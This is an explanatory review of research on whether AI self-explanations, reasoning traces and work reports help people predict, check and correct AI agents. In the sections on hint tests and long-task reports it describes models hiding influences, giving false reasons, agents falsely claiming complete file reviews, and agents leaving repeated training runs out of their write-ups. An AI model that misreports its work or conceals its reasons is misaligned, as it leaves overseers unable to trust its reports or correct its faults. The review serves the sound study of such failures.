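The denominator is the most that accuracy could improve. Suppose an observer sees the refund agent's decision on one request and predicts its decisions on similar requests with an accuracy of 0.70, and the agent's explanation raises that accuracy to 0.80. The gain is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.33, so the observer makes a third fewer mistakes. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanation made predictions worse.

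The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model read short descriptions from seven public datasets, made binary decisions about them, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave, and explained its decisions. The researchers paired each description with another that differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure, making 7,000 pairs. The observers were five language models, so the results don't show what people would learn from the same explanations.

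Every model's explanations improved the observers' predictions on average, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. GPT-5.2's explanations raised accuracy from 72.5 to 82.1 per cent, a gain of 35 per cent. The average gain was 43 per cent on diabetes but only 6 per cent on moral dilemmas, where the explanations from all four Gemma 3 models made predictions worse.

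Explanations helped partly by correcting the observers' tendency to expect the model's answer to change too often when the case changed. They roughly halved this error for the three weaker observers and reduced it by about a third for the two stronger ones. An explanation might do this just by making the decision look settled, without revealing the model's criteria.

Between 6 and 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. GPT-5.2 gave one of these when it had to choose between killing four men by driving straight on and killing four women by swerving. It chose to drive on. Its explanation was that the numbers were equal and that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

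The men died in both versions, which suggests that sex influenced the choice. However, each model answered each version only once. Someone who disliked the first decision and relied on the explanation might tell the model to be more willing to act. That correction would address a principle the model doesn't consistently follow and leave any bias against men in place.

Most of the misleading explanations did not fit this pattern. In income predictions, observers were misled more often when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly had trouble describing how they used relevant factors, and were not hiding social bias.

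### One score for two properties

The gain doesn't show whether an explanation is unsound or incomplete. Suppose two versions of the refund agent explain the same refusal, and an observer predicts 100 similar decisions. The first explanation mentions only the age of the purchase. The second mentions the age and the customer's non-standard English, but also cites the open packaging, which had no influence.

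| | Age only | Age, English and packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions without the explanation | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong predictions that it puts right | 10 | 18 |
| Right predictions that it spoils | 0 | 8 |
| Correct predictions with the explanation | 80 | 80 |
| Gain | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Both explanations score 0.33, but the manager should look for a missing factor in the first case and discard a false one in the second. The second explanation is far more useful for correction because it exposes the fault.

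The score also depends on which cases the researchers compare. Mayne and colleagues generated their descriptions from templates, so the writing style never varied within a dataset. A model biased against non-standard English could have scored well even if its explanations left out that bias.

### Does a model know itself better than others do?

An explanation can help an observer even if the model has no special knowledge of itself. A doctor who hears that a colleague diagnosed heart disease can often guess why. To test for such knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

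| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were better in every family, even when the substitute explanation came from a stronger model. Some of this advantage may come from a model's access to its reasoning trace, but the Gemma models, which don't produce one, also had a small advantage.

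The table also shows that an outside model could supply about nine tenths of the gain by working from the case and the answer. This matters for correction because a fault is often a way the agent departs from what others would expect. Another model asked to explain the refund agent's refusal would probably cite the purchase's age as well. Only the remaining tenth of the gain reflects anything particular to the model explaining itself, and it may not include the fault.

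Researchers call this special knowledge privileged access. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI systems, cites evidence against it. In one study, models were no better at judging the randomness setting used for their own text than the settings used for other models' text. Another found that a model with no access to its internal states can still pass standard tests of whether it can describe them. The results of Mayne and colleagues are therefore reasonable evidence of a small advantage in explaining simple decisions, but not of a general ability to introspect.

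### The case against trusting self-explanations

Herrewijnen and colleagues consider self-explanations "questionably faithful" for three reasons. Their first reason is that a model has no access to the process that produced its decision, because it writes an explanation in the same way as any other text. The advantage of models' own explanations counts against the claim that they have no access at all, but it is so small that it remains plausible that they have little useful access.

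Their second reason is that asking for an explanation may change the decision. Mayne and colleagues randomized whether the answer or the explanation came first, which stops one order from dominating the results but doesn't measure the effect of asking. A company could avoid part of this problem by having its agent explain every decision. If the manager asks for explanations only during an investigation, the agent may decide those cases differently from the ones that caused the complaints.

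The third reason is that models may give coherent but misleading accounts because they flatter users, invent facts or have biases. The explanations that misled all five observers confirm that this happens, but they were a minority, and many of the others were informative.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also object to the usual tests of faithfulness, many of which delete words from the input and check whether the decision changes. A language model may ignore the deletion and answer from general knowledge, or react to the odd wording of what is left. Mayne and colleagues avoid both problems by replacing one real case with another.

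Another objection is that a model can give different answers to the same input. Mayne and colleagues estimated that, given this randomness, the highest possible gain was 78 per cent for one model and 91 per cent for another. Both scored about 35 per cent, so randomness explains only a small part of the shortfall. The explanations were also incomplete because none mentioned that a decision could have gone the other way.

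Models may also react to trivial changes, such as a missing comma. Mayne and colleagues tried three versions of their instructions with one model, and its gain stayed between 26 and 30 per cent. This suggests that the model's gain doesn't depend much on the version of the instructions, but the comparison didn't test small changes to the cases.

Herrewijnen and colleagues don't answer this evidence directly, because they set simulatability aside in a footnote as rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. Their paper is still compatible with that of Mayne and colleagues, who show that self-explanations are informative on average but warn that an average may not be enough where safety is critical. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. A manager corrects the refund agent on the basis of particular explanations and can't tell which ones are misleading,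 so it is better to treat each one as a suggestion to test than as a finding.

### Influences that models leave out

Hint tests measure completeness for a single known factor by checking whether a reasoning trace mentions a hint that changed the model's answer. The hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, points to a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question.

Yanda Chen and colleagues published a prominent version of the test in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Models that had learned in training to exploit flaws in how their answers were scored mentioned doing so in their traces less than 2 per cent of the time.

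Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hints 40 to 90 per cent of the time, with an average of 70 per cent. Model size made little difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 per cent, nearly twice its earlier figure, but this may not mean that it had become more open about the hints, because Young used more explicit hints and a broader standard of acknowledgement, and the developer may have updated the model. A second way of marking the same traces raised the overall average from 70 to 83 per cent, so these rates are approximate.

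Models acknowledged 79 per cent of hints that supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answers, 54 per cent of those presented as a professor's opinion, and 36 per cent of those claiming that the model itself had previously chosen the suggested answer. All of these hints are explicit statements that a model can easily repeat. The effect of a customer's writing style is more diffuse, so the refund agent might be less likely to report it.

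A manager who read only the final replies would usually not have known about the hints. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 88 per cent of the reasoning traces but 29 per cent of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. The instructions asked only for an answer, so the models did not give false explanations by leaving the hint out.

Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations in Qwen 3 models' replies were more useful for prediction than their reasoning traces. Being asked for an explanation may have led the models to pick out the important factors. The traces were also more than five times as long, so a trace may be more complete but harder to use.

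Hint tests work only on models that are swayed by the hints. Mayne and colleagues point out that newer models are swayed less often, which leaves researchers fewer cases to judge. A model that ignores a hint such as a professor's opinion may still leave other influences out of its explanations.

Models can also give false reasons when asked directly about an influence on their answers. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They added to the model's reasoning trace a reason to leave out an obvious choice, then asked the model why that choice was missing. The reason was either plausible, such as that propagandists had misused Einstein's name, or extreme, such as hatred of humans.

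| Model | Disclosed a plausible reason | Disclosed an extreme reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 71% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 1% |

The models often gave an unrelated reason instead, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields. These explanations were incomplete and unsound, and they were least reliable about the reasons that most needed correcting. The experiment was artificial because the researchers supplied the reasons, and Hao and colleagues used a strict definition of disclosure. But asking an agent why it acted would be a poor way to find out that it had acted on a bad reason.

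### What agents report about long tasks

An agent that works alone for a long time usually finishes by reporting what it did. Users rarely follow each step, so they rely on this report. Researchers can compare the report with a log of the agent's actions, whereas the reasons for its decisions leave no such record.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 per cent of 435 reports from real programming work. They also analysed 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. Of these, 69 per cent overstated the success of the work, and 12 per cent gave a faulty technical explanation. This second sample includes only problems that users noticed, so the proportions may differ for problems they missed.

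The faulty explanations matter most for correction. In one case, an agent reported that a particular audio component was producing silence, although none of its observations singled out that component. A user who believed the report might have repaired the wrong part.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, separated false statements from omissions. They had 12 models review sets of files in which the researchers had planted defects. In 68 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though all the files would have fitted in its working memory. The reports on these incomplete reviews fell into three groups:

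| What the report conveyed | Share of incomplete reviews | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 53% | 58% |
| Did not mention the gap | 27% | 42% |
| Disclosed the gap | 20% | 77% |

Agents that had opened every file missed 32 per cent of the defects. Agents that disclosed a gap missed the most, but users could tell from their reports that more checking was needed. Falsely claiming to have checked everything discourages that checking, and not mentioning a gap may do the same. The overall rates probably exaggerate the problem in everyday work, because the researchers chose demanding reviews after simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

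In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found misleading omissions in the write-ups of agents it had asked to invent a method for training language models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the improvement from a recent human method and that Claude Fable 5's method did not help. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which let chance produce a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left its repeats out of its final write-up.

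The write-ups also described the agents' methods in detail without making clear that they did little or copied earlier work. Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". Like the refund agent's explanation, they were largely sound but badly incomplete. Someone checking each statement separately might have found nothing wrong. The researchers found the problem because they could read the transcripts and repeat the comparison.

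Much of the other evidence about research agents is less reliable. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) notes that this evidence comes almost entirely from expert reviewers or a single language model acting as judge, and that any checks on those judgements covered whole papers instead of individual claims. Yang and colleagues' study is more precise because one author compared each report's claims with the log and another verified the result.

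Software can do some of this checking. Yang and colleagues built a program that uses a language model and a list of common kinds of misreporting to compare each claim in a report with the agent's log. It found 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 per cent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60 per cent of them, and 79 per cent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The program is a practical safeguard for reports of actions. It would help less with the refund agent, whose log would record the refusal but not its cause.

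### Training models to report accurately

If training rewards explanations and reports for looking good, different training might make them more accurate. Smyth and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer a report that claims complete work over one that admits a gap. They cite OpenAI's account of its o3 model, in which OpenAI attributed the model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. In Smyth's test, 94 per cent of the incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading. The training may still have helped, since the models might have done worse without it.

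Training a model to explain its decisions is harder because nobody has a set of correct explanations to train it on. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) works around this by estimating which word in the input most influenced a model's prediction, then training the model to name that word. The model can learn only what the estimate captures, so it would not learn to report an influence spread across a whole message.

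A fixed set of answers can also go out of date, because training may change the reasons for the model's decisions. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) therefore derives its training signal from how the model's decisions change when the input changes. The paper also reports that models trained on example explanations struggled to state factors they had correctly identified as influential, so a model may leave out relevant information that it has.

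Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used established methods of analysing networks to generate the answers. They trained models to answer three kinds of question about a target model:

- What sort of input activates a particular internal feature?
- How would the output change if part of the internal computation came from a different input?
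- How would the output change without a particular part of the input?

The last question is closest to what a manager needs to know. The researchers found signs of privileged access on all three questions, but the detailed results for internal features suggest that the advantage comes from having internals similar to the target's, not from being the same model. A trained copy of the target, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 76 out of 100 for describing features it had not seen in training. The target's close relative Llama-3-8B scored 77, and Qwen3-8B, a similarly sized model from another family, scored 70.

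These results show that models can learn to describe parts of their computation, but the descriptions are still far from explanations a manager could use. A manager who knows that an internal feature responds to city names still doesn't know why an agent refused a refund. The training answers also contain whatever mistakes the analysis methods make. Li and colleagues left the target model unchanged while they trained its copy, so strictly speaking one model was explaining another.

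When a correction changes an agent's behaviour, its explanations have to change too. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained models to explain themselves using a fixed record of their past behaviour, and their behaviour drifted during the training. The models' explanations matched their new behaviour better than the old record did, although the training included no information about the drift. If the same holds for deliberate corrections, an agent trained this way might not need new example explanations after each one.

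## Whether explanations help people find faults or persuade them there are none

A manager who treats an agent's explanations as suggestions to test still has to choose which decisions to test. Explanations can influence that choice by helping people tell right decisions from wrong ones, or by making people accept more of the agent's decisions, whether right or wrong.

Many experiments report only the share of people's judgements that are correct, which can hide whether explanations help people find faults or persuade them there are none. Suppose the refund agent's manager reviews 100 decisions, 80 of them right and 20 wrong. The table gives hypothetical results for three such reviews.

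| | Right decisions accepted | Wrong decisions caught | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 70 |
| Explanations that help tell right from wrong | 66 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 80 |
| Explanations that persuade | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 |

Both kinds of explanation raise the number of correct judgements from 70 to 80. The persuasive ones do this by getting the manager to accept almost every decision, which works because most decisions are right. But the manager then misses 16 wrong decisions instead of 10, so the fault behind them is more likely to go uncorrected.

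A manager who catches a wrong decision still has to find its cause, and most experiments don't test whether people can do that. Two that come closer to testing it used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

### A flaw in an agent's forecasts

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) studied an agent that controls a tank in a simple war game. Each turn, the agent attacks one object on the map. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its allies take damage.

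The researchers explained the agent's decisions in two ways. Reward bars divided its forecast of future points into six types, such as points for destroying an enemy fort. Saliency maps, a kind of heat map, highlighted the objects that most affected the forecast. Following Kulesza and colleagues' principles, the researchers aimed for soundness by not simplifying the agent and for completeness by showing all its inputs and outputs. The 124 participants, who had never taken a course in AI, saw the bars, the maps, both or neither while the agent made 14 decisions.

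Afterwards, people who had seen both explanations gave significantly better descriptions of how the agent worked than people who had seen neither. When the researchers analysed the two explanations separately, the bars had a significant effect, while the effect of the maps fell just short of significance.

People who got better at describing the agent did not always get better at predicting it. Participants guessed each move before the agent made it. At three of the 14 turns, the people with both explanations did worst and those with none did best. On one of these turns, someone without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Someone with both tried to weigh the agent's own health, each object's side and the enemies' health, and guessed wrong. But the reward bars did help people predict one surprising habit, that the agent ignored enemy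 tanks if it had another enemy to attack.

The agent also had a flaw that the researchers called paranoia. It forecast heavy penalties for damaging its allies even when it was about to attack an enemy. During training it had sometimes acted at random to explore, and some of these actions hit allies. Its forecasts still allowed for such accidents, although it no longer acted at random.

Only eight participants described this flaw, and all eight had seen the reward bars. About half of the participants had seen them, so if the bars made no difference, the chance of this result would be about 1 in 250. Someone who only watched the game could hardly have found the flaw, because the agent never seemed to attack an ally when it had an alternative. A single figure for the total forecast would also have hidden it. This is good evidence that a more complete explanation can reveal a fault that is not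 visible in the agent's behaviour.

However, most people who saw the bars did not mention the flaw. The researchers had asked them to describe the agent's method, not to look for flaws, so more might have found it in a deliberate search. People who saw the bars also reported significantly more mental effort than people who saw only the maps.

Other flaws are easier to recognise. Anderson and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Greydanus and colleagues added hints to the screen of a video game and trained agents that relied on them. Saliency maps seemed to help people without AI training identify these agents. A map that highlights only the hints looks wrong at once. People had to realise that a forecast penalty was unrealistic to recognise the paranoia, which takes some knowledge of how the agent behaves.

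### Searching for what sets off a fault

A tool can help people search an agent's behaviour instead of giving them reasons for its decisions. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023) presents a tool that finds video clips of an agent in situations the user describes. For example, the user might ask for clips in which a simulated car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. The user describes the situation by choosing from menus, and the tool translates these choices into a logical formula and searches recorded drives for matching clips.

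The researchers made two faulty cars, each by joining two trained agents. The first agent drove normally until a trigger event, such as being in a certain lane next to another car, and then the second took over. In one car, the second agent preferred the top lane, and in the other it tried to hit other cars. Thirteen people with some training in AI looked for the triggers. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five watched clips that an algorithm had chosen as important and varied.

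In one task, participants picked the trigger from a list of four. All eight ASQ-IT users worked through the options until they reached the right one, and six recognised it as soon as they saw the matching clips. The five participants without ASQ-IT had to wait for a relevant clip to appear, and they mostly chose the trigger they had seen most often.

In a harder task, participants saw two clips of the car that tried to hit others and had to work out what triggered this behavior. After searching, six of the eight ASQ-IT users revised their first idea, and four of those six came closer to the truth. Only one of the other five participants revised theirs, and the new answer was worse.

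These numbers are only suggestive because so few people took part, but they fit the concern about narrative bias, which is that a system that chooses its own examples may never show the ones that reveal its faults. ASQ-IT users could look for evidence against their own ideas.

The clips are sound in that they record what the agent really did. How complete they are depends on the user's questions, which depend on a list of terms prepared by an expert. In a separate test with 40 people who had no background in AI, most could use the menus correctly, but some wanted to specify the car's speed or its distance from other cars, which the menus didn't include. A shop could build a similar tool for past refund requests. The manager could then search for messages in non-standard English, but only if somebody had labelled them.

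The participants also knew that the car was faulty and, in the harder task, what the fault made it do, so they only had to find out when it happened. The refund agent's manager, by contrast, has no reason yet to suspect a fault.

### Judging answers that people cannot check

A language model can justify a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help people notice its errors in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high school graduates eight difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, four of which were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem, and they earned a small bonus for each answer they judged correctly.

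The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation with arguments for the answer, or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against it.

Because half of the answers were wrong, a person could not improve their score just by accepting more of them. The share of correct judgements is therefore a fair measure of how well people told right from wrong. It is also the average of two other shares, the right answers accepted and the wrong answers caught, so the second can be calculated from the figures in the paper:

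> wrong answers caught = 2 × correct judgements − right answers accepted

For the answer alone, this gives 2 × 53.8 − 60.9 = 46.7 per cent.

| Shown with the answer | Correct judgements | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% | 60.9% | 46.7% | 47.3% |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 64.6% | 47.8% | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning trace | 60.4% | 76.0% | 44.8% | 41.9% |
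| One-sided explanation | 58.3% | 75.0% | 41.6% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 60.4% | 67.7% | 53.1% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table supports this only in part. People who saw the two-sided explanations did catch the most wrong answers, and people who saw the one-sided ones caught the fewest. But the reasoning trace improved people's overall judgement as much as the two-sided explanation did. People who saw the trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and about as many wrong ones, which the paper reports as 54.0 per cent with the trace and 54.2 per cent with the answer alone.

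The group that saw only the answer did worst on the paper's own measure of "false trust", shown in the last column of the table. Palod and colleagues attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge. That may be true, but participants in the other groups also knew little, so the explanations seem to have partly made up for it.

The groups also differed little in how many wrong answers they caught. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the standard error of the difference between two groups is about seven percentage points. The advantage of two-sided explanations over the answer alone is about the same size and could easily be due to chance. The rise in right answers accepted, from about 61 per cent to 75 or 76 per cent, is better supported because it is about twice its standard error.

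The participants' opinions of the explanations are more worrying than their scores. After each problem, they said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83 per cent of the one-sided explanations but only 56.5 per cent of the reasoning traces. Yet DeepSeek-V3, which had played no part in reaching the answers, wrote the one-sided explanations after DeepSeek-R1 had answered the problems.

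A feeling of understanding was also a poor guide to whether an answer was right. When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers and judged 55.8 per cent correctly. When they did not, they accepted 35.6 per cent and judged 66.7 per cent correctly. Some may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to accept the answer.

Palod and colleagues review other experiments with similar results. In 2024, Sharma and colleagues found that people who saw only one kind of explanation trusted a language model's responses as much when the explanations were unfaithful as when they were genuine. In 2025, Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Providing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, as did inconsistencies in the explanations.

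Two-sided explanations may be an easy way to make people more critical, but any benefit does not come from soundness or completeness as Kulesza and colleagues define them. These explanations give arguments for and against an answer without describing how the model reached it. If the refund agent had to argue against its own refusal, it might point out that the item was faulty and that the shop allows discretion after 30 days. This could help the manager see that the refusal was wrong. It would not reveal that the customer's English had influenced the refusal, so the manager might still correct the agent's treatment of older purchases rather than its response to the customer's English.

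### Errors in plain sight

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, obtained much better results by changing how the reasoning looked. Each of the 125 undergraduates in their study checked ten solutions to primary school mathematics problems in one of four layouts. They had to name the faulty step in any solution they thought was wrong.

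| Layout | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text with highlights, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Lines similar to program code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph of linked steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive layouts were significantly better than plain text for judging solutions and for finding the faulty step. The differences in time were not significant.

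The scores for judging solutions are less impressive than they look, because nine of the ten solutions each person judged were wrong. Someone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90 per cent, which is higher than the average for any layout. With only one right solution per person, the experiment also provides little evidence about how often a layout makes people reject good reasoning. The scores for finding the faulty step are more convincing, because people could not identify the step just by assuming the solution was wrong.

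These results don't contradict those of Palod and colleagues, because the tasks were so different. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose problems that their participants could not check, whereas here the errors were in the visible steps and participants could check every step. For example, one problem was to find the area of a bathroom that is ten six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. If a step gives the width as six feet, a reader can work out that it is five.

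Zhou and colleagues' experiment therefore tested proofreading. People were checking the text itself, so they didn't need to know whether it truthfully described a model's internal process. A clear layout should also help users find a false statement in an agent's explanation when they can check that statement. For example, if the refund agent says that the packaging was open, the manager can look at the customer's photograph. But a clear layout can't reveal that the customer's English influenced the agent if the explanation leaves that out.

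The experiment supports the principle of not overwhelming people. Every layout presented the same reasoning, so much of the improvement must have come from making it easier to follow, though the interactive layouts also summarised the facts of the problem.

### Explanations that persuade without trying to

Neutral language might protect people from being persuaded by agents' explanations. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested how much an explanation's style matters. They asked the language model GPT-4o to predict from short profiles whether a student would pass a course, or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Its predictions were right about 70 per cent of the time. It explained each prediction in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

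Each of the 320 participants made 20 judgements, seeing either the model's prediction alone or the prediction with one style of explanation. The researchers expected that as the explanations became more persuasive, people would follow the model more often and make less accurate judgements.

No style changed accuracy significantly. People followed the model more often when they saw explanations than when they saw the prediction alone, but the increase was statistically significant only for the neutral style. The increase was smaller with the extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

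Explanations made people rely on the model more but did not make them more accurate, even though the model was usually right. To find out why, the researchers looked at right and wrong predictions separately and found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong ones. When people saw only the prediction, they followed right predictions clearly more often than wrong ones, and explanations seemed to weaken this ability to tell them apart. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs confirmation.

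If the pattern is real, it is a direct example of the persuasive effect, and it occurred even though participants learned after each judgement whether they had been right. The refund agent's manager gets no such feedback, so would have even less chance of noticing a misleading explanation. The company could not solve the problem by telling the agent to avoid persuasive language.

Explanations from systems other than language models can also fail to improve people's accuracy. Marusich and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that older kinds of explanation, based on features or rules, often led to no better decisions than predictions alone. Explanations did help in some cases, such as an experiment on picking mushrooms.

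The explanations in this experiment were at least honest attempts to support the model's real prediction. Marusich and colleagues cite Danry and colleagues (2025), who found that deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. Unsound explanations can therefore be more persuasive than sound ones.

### Does correcting a system make people think it has improved?

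In explanatory debugging, people edit explanations as well as read them. Someone who has just corrected a system this way may assume the correction worked and stop looking for faults.

In an early experiment, reported in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), people who corrected a program that located faces in photographs trusted it less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it had improved. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan extended their experiment in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026) and added two more in which people corrected explanations.

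The program's accuracy stayed at 80 per cent in all three new experiments, so any improvement or decline that people perceived was not real. The program never learned from feedback, although the researchers told some participants that it did.

The face experiment had 107 participants, including some from the original study. One group only marked each result as right or wrong, while the other also redrew the boxes around the faces. Both groups came to think that the program was getting less accurate, and the group that redrew the boxes thought it had worsened more. The researchers suggest that people remember errors better if they spend time fixing them. But the two groups' trust did not differ significantly, so the larger experiment does not confirm the earlier result on trust, even though the paper's abstract says that feedback lowered trust. Being told that the program was learning made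 no significant difference either.

The other two experiments were closer to explanatory debugging. A naive Bayes classifier sorted passages from history and computer science textbooks and listed the five words that most influenced each decision. Some participants gave no feedback that could change the classifier, some corrected its decisions, and some also edited the list of words. One experiment had 144 online workers, and the other had 94 computing students, who saw the passages in varying orders.

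Editing the explanations had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the classifier was, how relevant they found its words or how much they trusted it. But people in every group thought it had become more accurate, including those who had no reason to think it was learning because the researchers had told them only that they were checking its quality. The students also found the listed words more relevant by the end than at the start.

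Correcting the classifier therefore did not create the illusion of improvement, but repeatedly seeing its explanations may have. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people adjusted their own mental models to accept the classifier's reasoning. They did not test this directly, and everyone saw the word lists, so there was no comparison group without explanations. They think the results for faces and text differed mainly because the choice of important words is partly a matter of opinion, while the presence of a face is not. They acknowledge that the text classifier also gave more explanation than the face program.

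The researchers had planted a fault in the text classifier by reversing the effect of three words, so that "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" counted as evidence for history instead of computer science. An attentive user might have noticed one of these words in the explanation of a wrong decision. The experiments measured people's impressions and not whether they found the fault, but it is not encouraging that people became more satisfied with the classifier the longer they used it.

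Other studies suggest that having some control over a system can make people less critical of it. Honeycutt and colleagues cite an experiment by Parra and Brusilovsky with a program that recommended research papers. People who could adjust how the program weighed its sources of information considered the same recommendations more relevant, and they tended to accept recommendations right after an adjustment. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it even slightly.

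These results don't prove that people were mistaken, because a recommendation may suit someone better after they have adjusted the program. The refund agent's manager would have less reason to react the same way. After telling the agent to be more lenient about the age of purchases, the manager might approve its next few decisions too readily, when it is most important to check whether the correction has worked.

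The participants in Honeycutt and colleagues' study may have felt less attached to their corrections than a real manager would. They had to give feedback on every item, the sessions lasted about 20 minutes, and nothing depended on the classifier afterwards. A manager chooses what to correct and may have to defend that choice to others. Honeycutt and colleagues call for experiments in which feedback is optional and participants care about the results.

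## Whether a correction changes what the agent does

Suppose the refund agent's manager discovers that customers' English affects the agent's decisions, and rewrites one of its explanations to remove that reason. The agent may still refuse the same kind of customer the next day. The result depends on how the explanation is connected to the decision and whether the change lasts beyond the corrected case.

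### What an edit can reach

An explanation can stand in three different relations to the decision it explains:

| Arrangement | Example | What an edit changes |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation displays the model's own parts | EluciDebug's bar chart | The model, and so every later decision that uses the part |
| The agent writes the text before it acts | A reasoning trace, or a robot's written plan | The rest of that run, if the action depends on the text |
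| The agent writes the text after it acts | The refund agent's reason for a refusal | Only the record, unless someone turns the edit into an instruction or a training example |

The refund agent explains a refusal after making it, so a manager who edits the explanation changes only the saved text.

*VERS* (2026) describes a method that gives a language model something like EluciDebug's editable bars. One program describes in words the model's internal state at some point in its reasoning. The researchers edit the description, and a second program turns the original and edited versions into numbers. They then add a small multiple of the difference between the two sets of numbers to the model's internal state.

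They tested single edits on 200 correct reasoning traces. In each trace they chose two points, one before an ordinary paragraph and one just before a paragraph that began with "Wait", and counted how often the model's next paragraph opened with doubt.

| Change to the model's state | Doubt at ordinary points | Doubt before "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit towards doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
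| Edit towards continuing | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random change of the same size | 6.5% | 94.1% |

The edits changed the model's behaviour in the intended direction where there was room for change. But unlike dragging a bar in EluciDebug, an edit only made the intended behaviour more likely. After an edit towards doubt at an ordinary point, the model still continued without doubt about two thirds of the time.

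### Editing a language model's reasoning

Most systems for correcting language models use the reasoning trace instead. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a prototype that divides a trace into a tree of topics. Users can add, edit, delete or regenerate any part of the tree, and Hippo pauses to ask them about assumptions, such as a traveller's budget. It then replaces the original reasoning with the edited version, and the model writes a new response from it.

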